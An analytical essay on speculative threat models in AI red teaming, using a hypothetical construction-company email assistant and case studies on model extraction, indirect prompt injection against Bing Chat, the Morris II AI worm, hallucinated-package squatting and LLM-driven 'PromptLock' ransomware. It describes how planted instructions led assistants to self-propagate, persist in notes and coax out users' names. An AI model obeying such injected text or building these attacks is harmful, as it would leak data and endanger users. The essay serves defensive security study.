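# Speculative threat models in AI red teaming: finding new attacks and keeping them realistic

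## What a threat model is, and what makes one speculative

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to show how an adversary could. The name comes from the American military, which used it as early as the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union, against a blue team that stood for the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security practitioners borrowed the term, and AI developers borrowed it from them. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives such a group two aims, to demonstrate the impact of a successful attack and to demonstrate what works for the defenders. An engagement is a single planned exercise. Its rules of engagement are the agreement between the red team and the host organisation on scope, permitted actions, limits and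 reporting.

In AI, the term "red-teaming" has come to be used more loosely. To many people, an AI red team is a group that prompts a model until it produces something it should not, often with no adversary in mind. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in its older sense. CSET (2025) also reported that participants in its December 2024 workshop on AI testing knew of no established best practices for red-teaming.

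A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know, what they can access, and what resources they have. A threat model is speculative if its attacker, method or target has not yet appeared in real attacks. Security researchers use speculative threat models to find weaknesses before criminals do. The danger is that defenders will spend scarce time and money guarding against an imagined attacker unlike anyone who exists or is likely to exist.

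### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, resources and constraints. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning similarly, by type of learning method, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, in a presentation for NIST, lists four kinds of attacker goal: disrupting access to a model, making it give wrong output, learning about its training data or parameters, and misusing it by getting around the owner's restrictions. A jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model produce content its developer has trained it to refuse, is a form of misuse.

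An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it, although people often discuss the two as one. White-box attackers can see a model's internals, while black-box attackers see only its inputs and outputs. But an attacker may know which model a company runs, and even have a copy of it, yet be able to reach the company's system only by email. Vassilev's list of attacker capabilities includes control over the training data, the model or the source code, and the ability to send queries.

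Resources are time, money, skill and computing power. Constraints are whatever the attacker cannot or will not do, usually because of a deadline or the risk of discovery. Vassilev unfortunately includes neither among the main dimensions, though a limited budget and the fear of getting caught are much of what distinguishes a thief from a grant-funded researcher.

As a hypothetical example, a construction company gives its staff an email assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. The assistant reads each employee's incoming mail, searches the internal files that employee is allowed to open, and can send replies without anyone's approval. Anyone can therefore put text in front of the assistant by emailing an employee.

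That opens the way to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, traces prompt injection to the lack of separation between data and code in current models. The company's instructions to the assistant and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and nothing reliably stops the model from obeying the stranger. The same work describes this danger in general terms, as a language model that takes in data an attacker controls and can also reach protected data the attacker cannot.

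Here is a complete threat model for the company's assistant, with the evidence behind each assumption. The evidence is as invented as the company.

| Part | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A rival bidding for the same public contract | The contracting authority publishes the list of bidders |
| Goal | To learn the company's price before bidding closes | The lowest price wins |
| Knowledge | Black-box: the rival knows which vendor's assistant the company uses, but not its instructions, its filters or the names of the files | The vendor names the company as a customer on its website |
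| Access | The rival can email any employee and read the replies, but has no login and cannot touch the model, its training data or the files | Staff addresses are public, and the assistant's settings permit replies to outsiders |
| Resources | One employee for two weeks, and a subscription to the same vendor's assistant for rehearsal | Bidding stays open for two weeks, and the vendor publishes its prices |
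| Constraints | At most twenty emails, none of which would look odd to a human reader | The tender rules exclude cheats, and mail logs show that new correspondents rarely write more often |

The rival sends a routine-looking enquiry with hidden instructions. If the attack works, the assistant follows those instructions, searches the employee's files for the bid and puts what it finds into its reply. The rival succeeds when the price, or enough information to work it out, reaches an address outside the company. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its stated goal, so merely getting the assistant to say something rude does not count. Researchers who made the attack work on a copy of the system, with a made-up price in the files, would have a proof of concept, which is a demonstration, without a real victim, that an attack can work.

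### Catalogues of what attackers do

A company that wants evidence about attackers, and not only about itself, gets it mainly from threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed evidence about what real attackers do. Analysts usually record it as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, a technique as the means of achieving that aim, and a procedure as the particular way an attacker has carried out the technique. An intruder may want passwords (tactic), take them from the operating system (technique), and do so with a specific tool on a specific kind of machine (procedure).

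ATT&CK is a public catalogue of TTPs kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE released it in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics, and draws most of its content from publicly reported incidents. Strom and colleagues say that relying on reported incidents keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. The catalogue first covered ordinary computer networks, but MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in the October 2026 version.

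ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE models it on ATT&CK and compiles it from both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams. The data published in July (MITRE, 2026) contain 16 tactics. One is gaining access to a model, which ranges from full knowledge of its internals to presence in the physical place where a system collects its data. To separate real attacks from demonstrations, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label with three values: "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since added a maturity filter to the website.

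The label is the closest thing the field has to an official mark of speculation, but it grades only the evidence that a technique has been used. In the July data, reading a target company's technical blog to plan an attack is only "Feasible", although anyone with a browser could do it. Attackers may also have used techniques that lack the "Realized" label. Strom and colleagues, writing about security incidents in general, concede that victims never make the vast majority public.

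Catalogues like these make adversary emulation possible: reproducing the behaviour of a particular attacker or type of attacker in an engagement. Unlike other writers, Strom and colleagues distinguish adversary emulation, which uses threat intelligence about specific adversaries, from red-teaming, which applies an adversarial mindset without such intelligence. Under NIST's broader definition, a red team may do either. Emulation of attacks on AI is new. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the first scenarios from MITRE's project included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, a system similar to the email assistant.

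### The conditions for speculating

A red team that kept strictly to the catalogues would never find anything new. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) addresses this problem while arguing that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming. Because red-teaming is expensive and there are many ways into a system, cybersecurity teams describe the goals, resources and TTPs of specific attackers, or types of attacker, and look for the weaknesses those attackers would be most likely to exploit. The paper recommends that AI red teams do the same. It also allows speculative threat models as a way to discover emerging techniques, especially for researchers, provided that the threat models are "comprehensive and grounded in reality" and that engagements emulate them accurately.

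They give these conditions only one sentence, so readers have to infer the details from the failures criticized nearby. A threat model isn't comprehensive if the team looks only at the AI model or ignores an easier path to the same end. Critics have said that jailbreak research ignores easier paths, since an attacker gains little from making a model reveal forbidden information he could have found by searching the web. The rival bidder also has easier paths, such as tricking or bribing an employee into giving away a password. A comprehensive threat model includes those routes and explains why he would bother with the assistant. If the explanation is weak, the company should improve its password security first.

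Grounding is harder to define. Sinha and colleagues object to speculation without a basis in "real-world threat intelligence", but nobody can have intelligence about an attack that has never happened. Taken strictly, their condition would rule out all speculation about new attacks. It becomes workable if a threat model counts as grounded when each of its assumptions rests on stated evidence about attackers, systems or costs. Strom and colleagues already do something like this in ATT&CK, which includes techniques from offensive research when they lie in areas that attackers are likely to exploit.

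An exercise emulates an attacker faithfully when the testers keep to the goals, knowledge, access and resources that the threat model gives the attacker. Feffer and colleagues suggest that anyone planning an exercise ask whether the testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary."

Sinha and colleagues report that some people reject the cybersecurity framing because they think AI differs in kind from other software, and that forcing its testing into an older discipline would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. They answer that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it, and will use whichever is easiest to exploit. This seems right for the email assistant, because the theft depends on file permissions and mail settings as much as on the model. The answer is weaker for harms such as a chatbot damaging a user's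 mental health, where there may be no adversary to emulate. Their paper is also a position paper. It draws on an earlier literature review, but does not test whether teams that meet the three conditions find more, or more serious, weaknesses than teams that do not.

### Speculative, ungrounded, unfaithful

These three words mean different things, though they are easily used as one general complaint about unrealistic testing. Only the second and third describe faults, and those faults are separate.

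The rival bidder is speculative because the company knows of no bidder who has stolen a price through an email assistant. His threat model is still grounded, because every line of it has supporting evidence and the attack method has some support from outside the example. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that some adversaries may hide prompt injections in emails or documents, using characters that a human reader cannot see.

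Now suppose the company's consultants assume that the rival has full white-box access to the vendor's closely guarded model, and never explain how he got it. This makes him much more dangerous, but it also makes the threat model ungrounded. A threat model with a familiar attacker can be ungrounded too. Fraudsters have long sent companies false invoices, so a threat model of invoice fraud isn't speculative, but if its writer assumes without evidence that one clerk in three will pay, its estimate of losses is unfounded.

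A red team can misrepresent an attacker even when the attacker is well documented. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* include one for APT3, a hacking group whose methods analysts have documented. A red team that claimed to play APT3, but started with an administrator's password from the IT department and used methods foreign to the group, might find real holes in the network but would learn little about how the company would fare against APT3. MITRE tells testers to stick to the group's known tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) but gives them some latitude in carrying them out. They need this latitude because few public reports describe how attackers chain their techniques together. MITRE filled the gaps from general red-teaming experience, so even its plan for this well-documented group is partly a reconstruction.

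Feffer and colleagues found less deliberate departures when they examined six publicly reported exercises on AI models. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. A determined attacker with a particular aim has no reason to do that. Subject experts sometimes received versions of a model without its safety guardrails. This is a sensible way to learn what the model can do, but it poorly imitates an outsider who has to get past the guardrails.

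### The worst attacker and the likely one

Whether an assumption is reasonable depends on what the threat model is for. One purpose is to bound the worst that any attacker could do. Another is to estimate what likely attackers will do. If *A* is the set of attackers under consideration, *L(a)* the loss that attacker *a* would cause, and *p(a)* the probability that *a* is the one who comes (with "nobody" as one of the possibilities, at zero loss), the two quantities are:

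- worst case = the maximum of *L(a)* over all *a* in *A*
- expected loss = the sum of *p(a)* × *L(a)* over all *a* in *A*

Adding a stronger attacker to *A* can raise the maximum but never lower it. Generous assumptions about the attacker are therefore safe when the purpose is to find a bound. A defence that holds against an attacker with white-box access, a large budget and unlimited attempts will also hold against anyone with less. But the same assumptions distort an estimate, because they shift probability towards people who will never attack. An estimate requires knowing the likely attacker's actual means and alternatives, and roughly how often they try.

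Suppose that white-box testers with unlimited attempts extract the bid price in 90 per cent of trials. Suppose also that the company estimates a 2 per cent chance that the rival tries at all and, if he does, a 30 per cent chance that he succeeds within twenty emails. The chance that it loses the price to him this way is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6 per cent. These numbers are made up, but a gap this large could easily arise in practice, and a company that read the 90 per cent as a forecast would badly overestimate its risk from this rival. It would be just as wrong to treat a failed attempt by a team playing the rival as proof that nobody could extract the price.

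Even the strongest red team cannot establish an upper bound on harm by attacking. As CSET points out, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. An upper bound has to come from the design of the system. To find one, nccdavid suggests treating the language model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything an attacker should not have. For the email assistant, this means assuming that the rival controls every word the model produces, then asking which files it can open and whom it can write to. If software outside the model blocks all replies to outside addresses, the rival gets nothing by that route, however clever his emails are.

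Sinha and colleagues give both kinds of advice without distinguishing them. They tell red teams to weigh each risk by the likelihood of exploitation, which requires an estimate. They also say that developers of open models must defend against adversaries with full white-box access and cannot fix vulnerabilities after release, which is worst-case reasoning. White-box access is a grounded assumption for an open model, since anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But the availability of the weights doesn't show how many attackers would bother to use them, which is a question about *p(a)*.

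## Demonstrated attacks that began with an imagined attacker

Researchers have found several new kinds of attack on AI systems by noticing a property of a system and asking who could benefit from exploiting it. If no product yet exists in which the attack would be useful, they assume one. Then they build a proof of concept, usually on a copy of the system or in their own accounts.

Five well-known attacks began with an imagined attacker between 2016 and 2025. In some cases the product was already on sale, while in others the researchers had to imagine the product too. The demonstrations also differ in which assumptions they tested and which they took for granted.

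### Copying a model through its prediction interface

In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms such as BigML offered machine learning as a paid service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer could then send the model inputs and receive predictions. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for queries. Such an owner wants strangers to query the model but also wants to keep it secret. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how badly these two goals conflict.

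The attacker has black-box access to a model, knows nothing about its parameters or training data, and wants a working copy. He may want to stop paying for queries, to learn about the private data behind the model, or to study a spam filter at leisure until he can get past it. The services were real, but the researchers imagined the attacker and inferred his motives from what the services charged and what people used them for.

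The services helped him by returning more than a verdict. With each predicted class they sent a precise confidence value. Take logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Its confidence value is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where *x* is the input, *w* the list of weights and *β* a constant. Rearranging gives

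ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker knows *x* because he chose it, and *p* because the service sent it. Each query therefore gives him one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 random queries will very probably reveal all of them.

Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests on its features, give no such equation. For these, the researchers used the confidence value to identify the path an input took through the tree. Inputs that follow the same path get the same value, so an attacker can work out where the tree branches by varying the input and watching for the value to change.

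On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied two logistic regressions with 650 and 1,485 queries, the first in 70 seconds. On BigML they copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, the second in about 35 minutes. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML's minimum charge for 1,000 queries ranged from $0.10 to $5, depending on the customer's subscription, so the largest of these thefts would have cost about $0.40 to $20. Withholding the confidence values, the obvious defence, did not stop theft. For several kinds of model, the copies still matched the target on more than 99 per cent of inputs, though copying took up to 100 times as many queries.

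However, the researchers had trained the extracted models themselves, in their own accounts and on public data. The experiment proves that models could be extracted from the services, but not what a stolen commercial model would be worth or whether a thief would find it cheaper to train his own. On Amazon, where model owners could not sell queries, an attacker who wants to avoid fees would be an unusual thief, since he would be a customer who has the service train a model on his own data and then extracts it to avoid paying Amazon for using it.

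### Instructions that arrive in the data

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the method the rival bidder uses against the construction company. The paper's attacker also has no login, and can plant instructions in web pages and code libraries as well as emails.

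This time the product was speculative as well. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, the researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models. They describe their mock-ups as "potential futuristic applications". The assistant could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up addresses and keep notes between sessions, but every tool returned prepared content and no request reached a real website. Bing Chat launched before the researchers had finished, which gave them a real product to attack.

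On the mock assistant, one malicious email made the model forward the same instructions to people in the user's address book. In another test the researchers had the assistant save malicious instructions in its notes, and then reset it. It behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation, at which point it read the notes and fell under the attacker's control again. (The instructions told it to talk like a pirate.)

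The researchers attacked Bing Chat as outsiders. They hid instructions in invisible comments on web pages stored on their own computers, then opened those pages beside the chatbot in Microsoft's browser. Depending on the instructions, the chatbot promoted a fake gift card, denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or steered the user away from the New York Times. In one session, the researchers had it try to get the user's real name, which they suggested a government hunting for journalists or whistle-blowers might want. They told the model to be persuasive without arousing suspicion but didn't say how. It began with small talk about the user's plans and job, and ended by offering a link to a secret online community with a code based on the user's name.

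Attacks on GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, were possible but less successful. They lost much of their effect when the poisoned text was inside a larger application.

Greshake and colleagues report no success rates. They argue that an attack spread over a live conversation is hard to score, and they leave the measurement to others. They say their prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They planted nothing on public pages, to avoid harming strangers, and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that resembled their mock email client. Their evidence shows that the attack can work on a real product, but it gives a company almost no help in estimating how often a planted instruction gets retrieved, gets obeyed and earns the attacker money.

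### An email that copies itself

Greshake and colleagues had already called their self-forwarding email a worm, meaning malicious software that spreads by itself from one system to the next. A year later, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) devoted a paper to the idea, *Here Comes The AI Worm*, and named their worm Morris II. Their attacker wants to write one email and have it spread from assistant to assistant with no further effort. This would work only if many people used email assistants that store incoming messages and draw on them when drafting new ones, both without asking.

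*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the worm is text that must do three things: jailbreak the model so that it puts the worm's instructions first, make the model copy the worm into whatever it writes, and carry a payload, such as an instruction to include private details from the victim's mail. Before drafting a message, assistants of this kind search the stored mail for anything relevant and add it to the model's prompt, a process called retrieval. If the search returns the poisoned email, the model may copy the worm into a new message. The recipient's assistant stores that message, and the process can begin again.

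Cohen and colleagues first tested the worm on three models, Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. They revised the paper in January 2025. The test network used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five messages generated by an infected assistant compromised a new assistant.

One in five sounds like the start of an epidemic, but it depends on who receives the messages. Suppose that an infected assistant sends *n* messages before someone cleans it up, that a fraction *f* of the recipients use a vulnerable assistant, and that each message to such an assistant infects it with probability 0.2. The expected number of new infections is then

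R = 0.2 × n × f

and the worm keeps spreading only if *R* is greater than 1. If everyone uses such an assistant, six messages are enough. If one recipient in a hundred does, the worm needs more than 500. The experiment measured something close to the 0.2. The value of *f* was an assumption about the future, and no laboratory could have supplied it.

Cohen and colleagues ran all their experiments in test environments, not against a public email service, as SoS-VO's *Here Come the AI Worms* noted at the time. The worm is described as "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the application still has to store, retrieve and process the email automatically. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes the earlier experiments as "toy sandboxes" with strong assumptions about the application, and points out that such a worm dies out once the assistant stops retrieving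 the poisoned message. It therefore builds a worm for OpenClaw, an existing system of AI agents, and attacks that system's actual architecture.

Another group has since imagined a more capable worm. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to examine each new machine, devise an attack for it and try something else if the attack fails. Its makers ran it inside a contained virtual network. Scientific American reported that they called self-sustaining threats of this kind "no longer theoretical" and that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The claim is fair if it means that someone has built such a worm, but it is still unknown whether the worm would survive on networks that its makers did not design.

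### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages (ready-made code) from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how an attacker could collect the names that popular models invent most often, register one of them, and fill the package with malicious code. Programmers who follow the model's advice would then install that code themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to access their computers or tamper with the model.

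The definition of an invented package in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) includes packages first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model cannot have known about them. The paper also separates natural inventions, which the model produces unprompted, from induced ones, where the user has asked for a package that does not exist. This attacker needs the natural kind, because an ordinary programmer has no reason to request a nonexistent package.

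The attacker's plan rests on several guesses. Models must invent package names often and repeat the same ones, or he will register a name that nobody sees again. The registry must accept the name, and a programmer must install the package without looking into it.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested the first two guesses by having 16 models, released between mid-2023 and mid-2024, write 576,000 pieces of code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which uses their work as its baseline, reports the results. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total, but 81 per cent of those names were each produced by only one model, so an attacker who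 wanted to catch users of many models at once would have had far fewer names to choose from.

Package hallucination rates depend on how researchers count. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the rate in one set of tests was 24.7 per cent, but it rose to 32.3 per cent when the researchers stopped allowing for a programming language's standard libraries. The choice of model matters even more. One small model among the eight in that study recommended 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 did not exist.

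*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* examines the third guess, whether an attacker could register the invented names, for the package names that all five of its 2026 frontier models invented. PyPI's security staff and the security firm Socket judged which names could be registered. This shows how later researchers can check a speculative threat model against evidence one assumption at a time.

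None of these counts measures how programmers behave. To estimate its losses, a company would also need to know how often its staff install a package only because a model suggested it, and whether its own software would block an unfamiliar package. Spracklen and several co-authors later proposed training models not to invent package names, using the registry to label each name as real or invented. They noted that an attacker could undermine this defence by registering an invented name beforehand, because the name would then be labelled as real.

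### Ransomware that writes its own code

Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that its operator can demand money. In 2025 a group at New York University (NYU) imagined a version that carries almost no attack code. Lead author Md Raz said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the group saw ransomware getting worse while AI was getting better, and suspected a threat combining the two that "hasn't yet been discovered in the wild". They set out to learn whether it was feasible.

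In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a program that contains instructions in plain English. When it runs, it sends them to a language model one task at a time and runs the code the model returns. The code surveys the machine, picks out valuable files, and then steals, encrypts or destroys them. Finally, the model writes a ransom note that mentions what it found. Because the model writes new code on every run, security software that looks for known malicious code has little to recognise.

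The paper lists a broad range of possible attackers, including amateurs, criminal gangs and state-aligned saboteurs, but is much more specific about what the attacker already has. The attacker's program is already running on the victim's machine with an ordinary user's rights, and it can reach a language model over the internet. The threat model doesn't cover how the program got there, spreading to other machines, deliberately evading security software, or negotiating and collecting the ransom.

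The researchers tested the prototype on a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a small industrial controller, with ten runs on each. For every run they planted ten sensitive files in a collection of 200 to 500. They used two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted files identified, average over the three machines | 63% | 69% |
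| Runs in which the program extracted the files' contents (company server) | 100% | 10% |
| Runs in which the encryption step succeeded (company server) | 80% | 90% |
| Successful encryptions that implemented the cipher correctly | 1 of 8 | All |

The larger model was better at programming but often refused to open private files, as it was trained to, though the program continued without that step. The smaller model seldom refused, but it made mistakes in the encryption. A criminal could write a special decryption tool to undo most of these mistakes, but a few might make files unrecoverable, leaving the criminal with less to offer in return for a ransom. Both models did worst on the industrial controller, where they identified only 38 and 48 per cent of the planted files. Many of those were configuration files, which are important for running the machine but do not look private.

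Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete attack costs about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. But they also explain that they avoided commercial services because providers block ransomware requests and suspend accounts, so the estimate uses the prices of a provider they expected to block the attacker's requests. An open-weight model has no fee per request, but someone has to supply the computer, and theirs had two professional graphics processors with 45 gigabytes of memory each. The claim that cheap automation will make small victims profitable also depends on the infection and payment stages, which the experiment left out.

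They also closely monitored one attack on the simulated company server and saw none of the heavy disk activity that usually reveals ransomware. But the program had encrypted only nine files. Encrypting so few would cause little disk activity whoever did it, so the lack of activity is at least partly due to the choice to encrypt so few.

### How a prototype became "PromptLock"

During final testing, the NYU group uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a Google site where anyone can have a suspicious file scanned. They did not clearly mark where it came from, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The Slovak security company ESET found it there, named it PromptLock, and announced it on 27 August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

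ESET (2025) said from the start that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, and its longer write-up added that nobody had seen it in an actual attack. Tom's Hardware nevertheless headlined its story *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* and credited the invention to "hackers" in the subtitle. The NYU group then came forward. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of PromptLock's origin two days after its announcement, while ESET's own correction is dated 3 September, a week after the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine and other outlets added notes to their stories.

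Some corrections introduced new errors. iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files to be working ransomware made by criminals, which is not what ESET had published. It also reported that the models had flagged between 63 and 96 per cent of sensitive files, but in the NYU paper the two models averaged 63 and 69 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is how often the larger model carried out its attack on files it had already chosen.

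ESET stood by its findings and still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. This is right in a narrow sense, since the program exists and does what ESET described. But readers will assume that a "case" of ransomware involves a criminal and a victim, and here there was neither. The phrase "in the wild" was misleading in a similar way, because ESET had found the file in a public place, not on a victim's computer.

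Raz told CyberScoop that the upload had been a stroke of luck and that coverage spread because people thought the threat was real. In a statement to iTnews, he argued that the mistake proved such systems were sophisticated enough to deceive security experts. This argument is weak, because ESET had a file that didn't identify its author and still concluded, correctly, that it was probably a proof of concept. The confusion was about who had made the program, and it doesn't show how dangerous the program would be in a criminal's hands. If anything, the episode shows how easily a demonstration can be mistaken for evidence of its own threat model. An analyst who counted PromptLock as a real attack would have treated the researchers' own program as confirmation of the threat they had imagined.

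Better labelling would have prevented most of this. A line in the file naming the university and a contact would have answered ESET's main question. Anyone who publishes or reports a demonstration can also state who built it, whether it has reached a victim, and whether it works outside the laboratory. The last point matters because the NYU paper says the researchers released no usable samples, yet a sample was on VirusTotal. iTnews reported that the prototype did not function outside the laboratory, which would explain the discrepancy. Some catalogues already distinguish demonstrations from real attacks. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classes the prototype as a hazard, meaning that it could lead to harm but has not (*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, 2025). MITRE's labels for ATLAS techniques would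 also keep it out of the "Realized" class, provided that whoever applied the label knew where the file had come from.

Google has since reported real malware that uses language models, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. The NYU group's guess about how malware would develop looks sound because of Google's observations, but the false alarm is not evidence for it.

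### A weakness that came before its attacker

The most studied weakness in machine learning has a different history. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, reported that a change too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. To make one, Szegedy and colleagues took an image *x* and looked for the smallest change *r* that would push it into a chosen wrong class *l*:

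minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where *f* is the classifier and *x* + *r* must still be a valid image. They also found that an image altered to fool one network would often fool another that they had trained separately.

They were studying the odd behaviour of neural networks and did not start with an imagined attacker, such as a thief or saboteur who wanted an image misread. Other researchers later proposed attackers in a very large literature, and critics have complained that many of these attackers are unrealistic.

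The weakness is certainly real, and Sinha and colleagues observe that after more than a decade of study, researchers have made little progress in protecting image classifiers against it. But this evidence establishes only that the method works. A threat model also has to cover who would use the method, what they would gain, and why they wouldn't choose something simpler, such as covering the camera. More experiments on the method wouldn't answer those questions. Tramèr and colleagues had far less evidence that their attack worked, but they had thought harder about why anyone would use it.

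Adversarial examples also show the limits of early warning. The usual reason for speculating about attacks is to give defenders time, which they can often use to write a small patch for ordinary software. But many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Greshake and colleagues were pessimistic about prompt injection for the same reason, and compared fixing individual jailbreaks to whack-a-mole. If the model can't be fixed, the warning is still useful to people who decide what to connect it to, provided it reaches them before they connect it.

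### The speculations nobody remembers

We can't tell from these five successes how often speculation leads to a working attack, because the cases are well known as a result of having succeeded. A researcher who imagines an attacker, spends two months on a proof of concept and gets nowhere will usually move on to something else, and nobody keeps a list of such attempts. The success rate would be 50 per cent if ten groups tried, but half of one per cent if a thousand did.

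Counting published papers doesn't solve the problem. Let *q* be the true share of speculative attacks that turn out to work, *a* the chance that a working attack gets published, and *b* the chance that a failed one does. The share of published attacks that work is then

aq / (aq + b(1 − q))

Suppose only one speculation in ten works, and researchers publish 80 per cent of the successes but only 2 per cent of the failures. The published record will show a success rate of about 82 per cent. If half of all speculations work, it will show about 98 per cent. These invented figures illustrate why the record is a poor guide to how often speculations work. A fivefold difference in the true rate changes the published rate only modestly, and a small change in the habits of authors or journals could hide that difference altogether.

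"Works" can also mean several things. An attack may succeed in a laboratory, succeed against a real product, be taken up by criminals, or cause serious losses, and presumably fewer imagined attacks reach each stage than the one before. The five demonstrations are mainly evidence that such attacks can succeed in a laboratory, and the attacks on Bing Chat are evidence that they can succeed against a real product.

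The papers openly report some attacks that only partly worked. The injections into Copilot became less effective in larger applications, and the larger of the NYU group's models refused to read the files. These failures occurred in projects that succeeded overall, so they help a reader judge the particular attack but provide no evidence about projects that never became papers.

None of this weakens the individual results, but a red team deciding how much of its budget to spend on imagined attackers needs to know how often speculative threat models lead to working attacks, and that rate can't be calculated from the successes alone. To measure it, someone would have to list speculative threat models before anyone tested them, date the list, and later report the outcome of every entry.

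## Expert panels and structured forecasts of future attacks

Several groups of experts have published lists of attacks they expected or feared from AI, and the earliest lists are now old enough to check. Some groups started from the design of a system, and others from an imagined future, a list of threats to rank, or the record of past attacks. The starting point largely determines which attackers a method can find.

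### Four starting points

An attack tree starts from a system and one goal. The analyst writes the goal, such as learning the bid price, at the top and the ways of reaching it below, each divided into smaller steps. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed. If each step has an estimated cost, the analyst can work upwards, adding the costs where the attacker needs every step and taking the lowest where any one will do. The figure at the top is the cost of the cheapest attack. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized the method in 1999.

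STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the same year, also starts from the system. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst checks each part of a system diagram for every kind of threat.

A scenario workshop starts from a future setting. The US Army has used threatcasting, a strict version developed by the futurist Brian David Johnson. Small groups study current trends, imagine a specific person in a specific place about ten years ahead, and write down what happens when an attack reaches that person. They then work backwards to the decisions and warning signs that would have come before the attack.

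Expert ranking starts with a list of threats and pools people's judgements about which are worst. The remaining method starts with attack chains, the sequences of stages real attackers have followed, and looks for a stage that AI would make easier.

### The email assistant, examined twice

Suppose the construction company's security staff apply STRIDE to their email assistant. They think of an outsider who writes as a colleague (spoofing), a supplier who plants a false delivery date in the stored mail (tampering), and a flood of long emails that uses up the month's paid quota (denial of service). The rival bidder fits both information disclosure and elevation of privilege, because he uses an employee's right to open the file. Repudiation leads them to a less obvious problem that involves no criminal. The assistant accepts a subcontractor's offer, the employee denies having agreed to it, and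 nobody can tell from the mail log whether the assistant or the employee wrote the reply.

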